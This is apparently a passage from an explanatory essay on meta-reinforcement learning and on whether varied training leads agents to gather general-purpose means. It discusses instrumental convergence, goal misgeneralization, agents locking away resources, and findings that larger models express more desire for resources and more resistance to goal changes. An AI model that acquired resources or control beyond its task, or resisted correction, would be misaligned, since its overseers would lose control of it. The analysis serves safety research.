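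The model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first attempts most tasks 20 times. The researchers pair its best attempt, the one that succeeds in the fewest turns, with a worse one. They then train the model to imitate the best attempts and prefer them to the worse ones. This training doesn't directly reward asking questions, so favoring quick successes encourages questions that reveal a lot.

After training on all 10 groups, the model's average success rate rose by 47% of its original value. A more informative test left one group out of training. In the bandit group, the model gets 20 pulls to find the best arm and then names it. Training only on the other nine groups raised its success rate there from 42.25% to 62.25%. So some of what it learned from word games and puzzles carried over to a different kind of problem, although the test used a single bandit problem. Transfer to Mastermind,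 a code-guessing game, was minimal.

In PAPRIKA, the model asks questions and uses the answers within a single attempt, which shows that repeated trials aren't essential if an attempt leaves enough time to use the information. But only the final answer counted in the bandit test, so exploring didn't reduce the model's reward, and the result doesn't show that the model would give up reward to learn something. PAPRIKA also needs a model that already explores well in some of its attempts, since training can only reinforce behavior that occurs.

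*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced LaMer, a method closer to the original form of meta-reinforcement learning. LaMer gives a language model up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting position. After each failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Training rewards each attempt partly for the success of later attempts, and rewards each reflection according to how the next attempt goes.

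They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; MineSweeper; and Webshop, a simulated online store. For comparison, they trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts per update. This table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, using the best of four ordinary methods:

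| Environment | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

With three attempts, LaMer's advantage was about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, with the last two in the wrong order.) Extra attempts helped LaMer's agents a lot but hardly helped the ordinary ones.

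LaMer's first attempts were worse than the ordinary agent's on MineSweeper and Webshop. The model may have given up some early success to gather information. A simpler explanation is that it had less practice at succeeding immediately, because each update used only eight separate first attempts per task, compared with 24 in ordinary training.

Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's agents tried more varied sequences of actions than agents given ordinary training. The untrained model's sequences varied most, so LaMer preserved more of that variety than ordinary training did. Variety isn't the same as experimentation, since a model can learn where a mine is just by trying to win.

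The reflections accounted for much of the improvement, at least on Sokoban. When the model could see its earlier moves but not its reflections, it solved 34.8% of the puzzles within three attempts, fewer than the ordinary agent. When it could see only its reflections, it solved 56.4%. A Sokoban player can see the whole puzzle, so the model was correcting its plans there rather than discovering facts about the world.

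LaMer's training also helped agents with unfamiliar tasks. In a fourth environment, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer's agent succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that required cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent, and at 50.2% of tasks that required moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

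Neither PAPRIKA nor LaMer included a test like Norman and Clune's safe arm, so it isn't clear whether language models fail in the same way. LaMer's usual settings gave the models limited reason to sacrifice a first attempt. A success is worth 10 points on the first attempt, but the discount between attempts reduces this to 6 on the second and 3.6 on the third.

If a model has a 50% chance of winning each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts, trying to win each time earns about 7 points on average. If it instead spent the first attempt only on investigating, and this guaranteed a win on the second, it would earn 6. With a weaker discount, a win is worth 9 points on the second attempt and 8.1 on the third. Investigating first would then earn 9 points, and trying to win each time would earn about 8.3. When Jiang and colleagues varied the discount, the weaker one worked better for MineSweeper,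 while the stronger one worked best for Sokoban and Webshop.

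## Does varied training select for general-purpose means?

Varied training selects for general-purpose skills and knowledge. In one game, agents also learned to wall in a whole area because they couldn't tell which part they would need. There is much less evidence that such behavior carries over to new settings and becomes a general tendency to gain resources or control, which matters most for AI risk.

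### The argument and where it comes from

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train an agent on varied tasks.
2. Some means, such as tools, money or a safe position, help with most of those tasks.
3. Training therefore favors policies that obtain these means early, whatever the task.
4. The habit carries over to new settings, where it may include gaining resources or control that nobody meant the agent to have.

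Two papers supply most of the reasoning, though neither puts it in quite this form. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that diverse environments favor policies that search, meaning that they compare possible actions or plans by some internal standard and pick the best. Training can put its effort into tuning the policy's response to each situation, or into building a search procedure that finds a response on the spot. In their toy model there are $N$ situations, each requiring a different response. Training has a total effort of $P$ to spend, and $f(x)$ is the effort it takes to teach the policy to search by an amount $x$ in each situation. The best $x$ maximizes

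$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The model divides tuning effort by $N$ because that effort has to cover all the situations, but it doesn't divide $x$ because the policy can use its full search ability in every situation. Suppose, for illustration, that $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2$. With 2 situations, the best $x$ is 1, and 99 of the 100 units of effort go into tuning. With 20 situations, the best $x$ is 10, and all 100 units go into search.

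Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications. It also doesn't involve gathering resources, only how a policy chooses its actions. It therefore supports the argument only indirectly, since a policy that plans could work out that resources are useful.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, come closer to the argument above. They consider a future system that is trained first on large amounts of data and then on a wide range of computer tasks, with human feedback as the reward. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a policy is more likely to learn a goal if pursuing it is consistently correlated with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training might keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. But this is a single example in a discussion of accidental correlations, and they acknowledge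 in the same passage that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many of those correlations, so in their account variety can prevent wrong goals as well as cause them.

They also use an older idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *instrumental convergence* in 2012. The idea is that certain subgoals, such as acquiring tools or persuading others to help, are useful for almost any final goal. This doesn't depend on varied training, because an agent trained on a single task could reason the same way if it were good enough at planning. An agent might therefore gather resources in a new setting out of habit, because gathering was associated with reward in training, or because it planned ahead and concluded that the resources would help.

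### Does the agent know what it will need?

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two steps alone. Suppose a building has four rooms. A side door leads to one of them, and a hall leads to the other three. In each episode the target is in a random room, and the agent can't turn back once it has chosen the door or the hall.

An agent that knows the target from the start takes the hall in three episodes out of four, because the target is there. An agent that learns the target only after choosing should take the hall every time, since this gives it a 75% chance of success instead of 25%. Only the second agent has learned to keep its options open. Varying the target teaches this only if the agent must also choose before it knows what it will need.

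Ngo and colleagues cite a theorem by Turner and others that generalizes the case of the agent that knows its target. The theorem defines the power of a state as the average value an agent could get from it across many reward functions. In a wide class of environments, optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards tend to move toward states with high power. But each of those policies is optimal for one known reward. The theorem therefore implies that many goals lead through the hall, but not that training one agent on many goals would make it prefer the hall when its target is elsewhere.

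That preference could also be a habit caused by a gap in the training range. If the target is never in the side room during training, an agent will always take the hall, even if it knows the target, and it may keep doing so when the target is behind the side door.

So it matters what each agent was uncertain about. The table below also covers two experiments with objects: a hide-and-seek game from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) and a maze from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021).

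| Agent | What it knows about its task | What it has to find out or prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Puck-pushing arm | Its target | Physics |
| OpenAI's robot hand | Its current target | Physics and all later targets |
| XLand agents of 2021 | Its goal | Unseen parts of the world, other players' goals |
| AdA | Its goal | Hidden rules |
| Hide-and-seek players | Its team's goal | What the opponents will do |
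| Hiders with moving food | Its team's goal | Opponents, and where food will appear next |
| Keys-and-chests agent | Its goal, which never changes | Very little |

Of the systems trained on varied physics or tasks, the robot hand comes closest to facing unknown future demands, because it is given each new target only after reaching the last. A block in the middle of the palm is probably easier to turn in any direction than one near the edge, so the hand could get more reward by finishing each turn with the block near the middle.

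In OpenAI's simulated runs, the Rubik's cube usually lay in a convenient position after a few flips. But flipping may leave the cube there whatever the next target is. Neither of OpenAI's papers tests whether the hand keeps the cube in a flexible position because the next target is unknown. If a policy that received the next target in advance left the cube in a different position, that would show that the uncertainty matters.

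### Skills, information and things in the world

An agent can hold general-purpose means in three places, and the evidence differs a lot between them:

| Where the agent holds it | Examples | When the agent loses it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Finding a route, gripping, recognizing success | Only through further training | Strong |
| The network's memory | The size of a cube, the rules of a game | When the memory resets | Strong for agents with suitable memory |
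| The world | A safe position, a locked ramp, an ally | When the environment resets | Limited |

The evidence that varied training selects for general-purpose skills is the XLand agents' performance on new games. The evidence for information is AdA's improvement from trial to trial and the rough record of the cube's size in the robot hand's memory. Arguments about AI risk are mostly about things in the world, because those are what an agent can take away from people. An agent can get better at finding routes without closing anyone else's, but if it holds every ramp, the others have none.

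Resets also limit what training can reward. An agent loses whatever it has gathered when the episode ends, so gathering increases its reward only if it can use the result before then.

XLand provides little evidence on this question. Its agents held a hilltop, but their goal required them to be there. They also increasingly preferred an uncontested sphere, but they might simply have preferred its colour, purple. Hide-and-seek and the maze are more informative.

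### Locking away the ramps

In Baker and colleagues' game, one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls that change from episode to episode. Players can move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. After that, each hider earns 1 point per step if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other reward is a penalty for leaving the arena, so players earn nothing just for touching objects.

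At first, both teams ran around. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build forts from boxes and lock them in place. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a fort and climb in. Within another 10 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before building. The seekers eventually found a flaw in the simulation that let them ride on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using.

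The agents learned to deny objects to others without being rewarded for it. But the goal was the same in every episode, so locking ramps was a means to one goal, not many. It was also a response to a specific threat, since the hiders started doing it only after the seekers had learned to climb.

Baker and colleagues found that randomizing the arena helped these strategies emerge. They reduced the variation step by step and counted how many of the six stages appeared (locking the ramps is the fourth):

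| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

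With random walls, varying the teams and boxes made no difference. Stages disappeared only when there were no walls. But removing the walls both reduces variety and takes away something to build against, so a lone hider may be unable to finish a fort in time. A fairer comparison would keep the walls but fix their positions.

A simpler arena in the same study comes close to this, with fixed inner walls and only the doors and starting positions varied. The hiders still learned to pull the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. Agents can evidently learn to control the ramp without much randomization, though they seem to need opponents who use ramps.

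A less famous version of the game is better evidence for step 3. Baker and colleagues added food that hiders could eat for extra reward while hidden. When a hider ate a piece, a new one appeared at an unpredictable spot within a square in the center of the arena, so a fort around the current piece would soon be in the wrong place. The hiders learned to build a fort large enough to enclose the whole square.

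This is a clear case of agents securing more space than they currently need because they don't know where they will need it later. But the behavior depended on the size of the square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the behavior emerged after about 15 billion samples of experience. When they were a fifth as long, it took about 45 billion. When they were a quarter as long, so that the square covered about 6% of the floor, the hiders gave up on the food and built a small fort for themselves. They secured the extra space only when doing so took little enough effort, or perhaps only when the strategy was easy enough to discover.

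The uncertainty that matters here is within the episode, as in the building with the hall. Baker and colleagues don't test whether varying the game between episodes matters, or report how much larger these forts are than forts around food that stays in one place.

### Collecting too many keys

Langosco and colleagues tested what happens when a useful means stops being useful. Their agent moves through a maze with keys and chests, and picks up keys by touching them. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward.

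The maze layout changed constantly in training, but there were always twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so the agent should collect them all. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half of the keys are useless, and fetching them only delays the reward.

The agent routinely collected all the keys anyway before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys it collected on average, but its reward was much lower than in training.

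This is the most direct evidence that an agent can keep gathering a means after it stops being useful. Langosco and colleagues suggest this may happen because collecting keys went along with reward in training and is a less sparse goal than opening chests, since the agent needs a key to open any chest. Varied layouts made the agent good at getting around mazes, but the excess came from the shortage of keys, which was the one thing that never varied in training.

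*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze and explains why training can fail to correct the problem. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests, so they earn nearly the same reward. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent makes long detours and earns less reward than the second. Training can correct the mistake only if it includes enough levels of the second type.

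More variety of the right kind did help in CoinRun, another game that Langosco and colleagues tested. The agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, the agent learned to run to the end and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that even when the training coins were spread over only the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find them anywhere.

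A little variety isn't always enough to break a habit. Langosco and colleagues had an agent find cheese in a maze, and gradually enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed apparently depends on the game, and nobody seems to have measured it for gathering keys.

### What a capable agent must know

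There are also mathematical results about knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. The earlier example of a hand gripping cubes shows the idea. The fast grip is the better choice only if more than 75% of the cubes are rough. Suppose that a share $r$ of the cubes is normally rough and we don't know $r$. We replace a share $q$ of the cubes with rough ones and tell the hand what $q$ is, so the share of rough cubes becomes $q + (1 - q)r$. If an optimal hand switches to the fast grip at $q = 0.5$, then

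$$0.5 + 0.5r = 0.75$$

and $r$ must be 0.5. A hand that switches at the right point must somehow have the value of $r$ built into its policy. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments, enough tests of this kind reveal every cause that matters for the reward. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

The assumptions are strong. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, and its decision can't affect that environment. The second condition fits a doctor's diagnosis but excludes robots and game players, whose actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up whose title describes this extension, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

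Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that do affect their environment. The agent receives a goal made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. It must be able to achieve all goals of up to $n$ steps with a probability that is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query its policy can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

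$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices together provide an estimate of the probability. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 50 steps, and about 0.01 if it can handle 5,000. If the agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

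Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, the recovered model became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. The extra knowledge an agent needs to cope with every change of dynamics is causal. If two things always change together, an agent can plan around them without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know once someone interferes with one of them.

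The theorems are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. They apply to agents that already perform well, and Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a model doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. The fixed rule described earlier, which stabilized two opposite systems, isn't a counterexample, because it handles only those two systems and isn't optimal for either.

Richens and colleagues show that the policy "contains" a model in the sense that it encodes one, and they say explicitly that the agent might not use it to plan. Lange and Kording note that reinforcement learning can produce adaptive behavior in a purely reactive system with no explicit model. That is compatible with the theorem, since a large enough set of good reactions would also encode how the world works.

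The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, but randomized training usually hides part of it. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

A world model is perhaps the best example of a general-purpose means in an agent's weights, because the agent can use it to plan for any goal in that environment. The theorems therefore support the argument about knowledge, but they don't cover gathering objects or influence. The 2025 theorem even assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never permanently lose an option, which removes one of the main reasons for securing things early.

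### Would the habit carry over?

Step 4 is more plausible than the small games suggest. Varied training removes cues that predict reward in only some tasks, as it did with the position of the coin. But having money might predict success in nearly every task a business assistant receives. As tasks become more varied, general-purpose means make up a growing share of what still correlates with reward. If Ngo and colleagues are right about which goals policies learn, a policy is likely to learn the goal of gathering such means. They add that the correlation needn't be perfect, because a policy could learn this goal along with a few exceptions.

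An advanced system may also generalize more broadly than a maze agent. Ngo and colleagues mention InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. A policy with an abstract concept of a resource could move from saving money in one task to collecting computing power in another. The keys-and-chests agent probably couldn't generalize this way, since it didn't distinguish keys in the maze from pictures of keys in its inventory.

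For language models, Ngo and colleagues cite two studies. Pan and others (2023) found that models trained to maximize their score in text-based social games took the most power-seeking actions. Perez and others (2022) found that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed more desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. Neither study shows that varied training caused these tendencies. Seeking power in the games may have been a good way to score, and the second study measured what models wrote about themselves, which they may have picked up from human text.

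There is also a good case against step 4. Realistic tasks vary in how much gathering they require, and in many of them extra gathering wastes time or money. Training on those tasks would penalize an agent that gathers too much, as levels with surplus keys would have done in the maze. In CoinRun, correcting 2% of the levels made a big difference. Excess gathering is most likely to persist where training tasks never penalize it, for example because the simulation provides free storage and nobody else needs the objects.

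Episode length matters too. An agent with two minutes to play has little reason to gather more than it can use in that time, and the hiders gave up even on food when enclosing it became too hard. Ngo and colleagues reply that policies may extend their goals beyond the periods they trained on, and that developers may train them directly on long tasks such as running a large organization. In such training, resources gathered early could help the agent many times before the reset.

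Evidence of transfer between tasks is weak even for skills. Baker and colleagues gave their trained hide-and-seek agents further training on five new tasks in the same simulated world. On three of them, including one in which they had to lock a box and find their way back, the agents did slightly better than agents that started from scratch. Another task was to build a shelter around an object, which is close to what they had practiced for hundreds of millions of episodes, but they learned it slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up no better. The test measured how fast the agents learned, not what they did by default, so it doesn't rule out that they would have tried to lock every ramp they saw. But the results give little support to the idea that such behavior carries over easily.

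An agent that plans doesn't need such a habit. It could enter a new setting, work out that money or allies would help, and try to get them. Varied training may contribute to this by favoring search and an accurate world model, even if it doesn't teach the agent a tendency to gather anything. How much the agent would gather depends on its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee needs to keep running only until the coffee arrives. A goal with no end point would give an agent a reason to keep gathering, but an agent that plans could also recognize when a task needs almost nothing.
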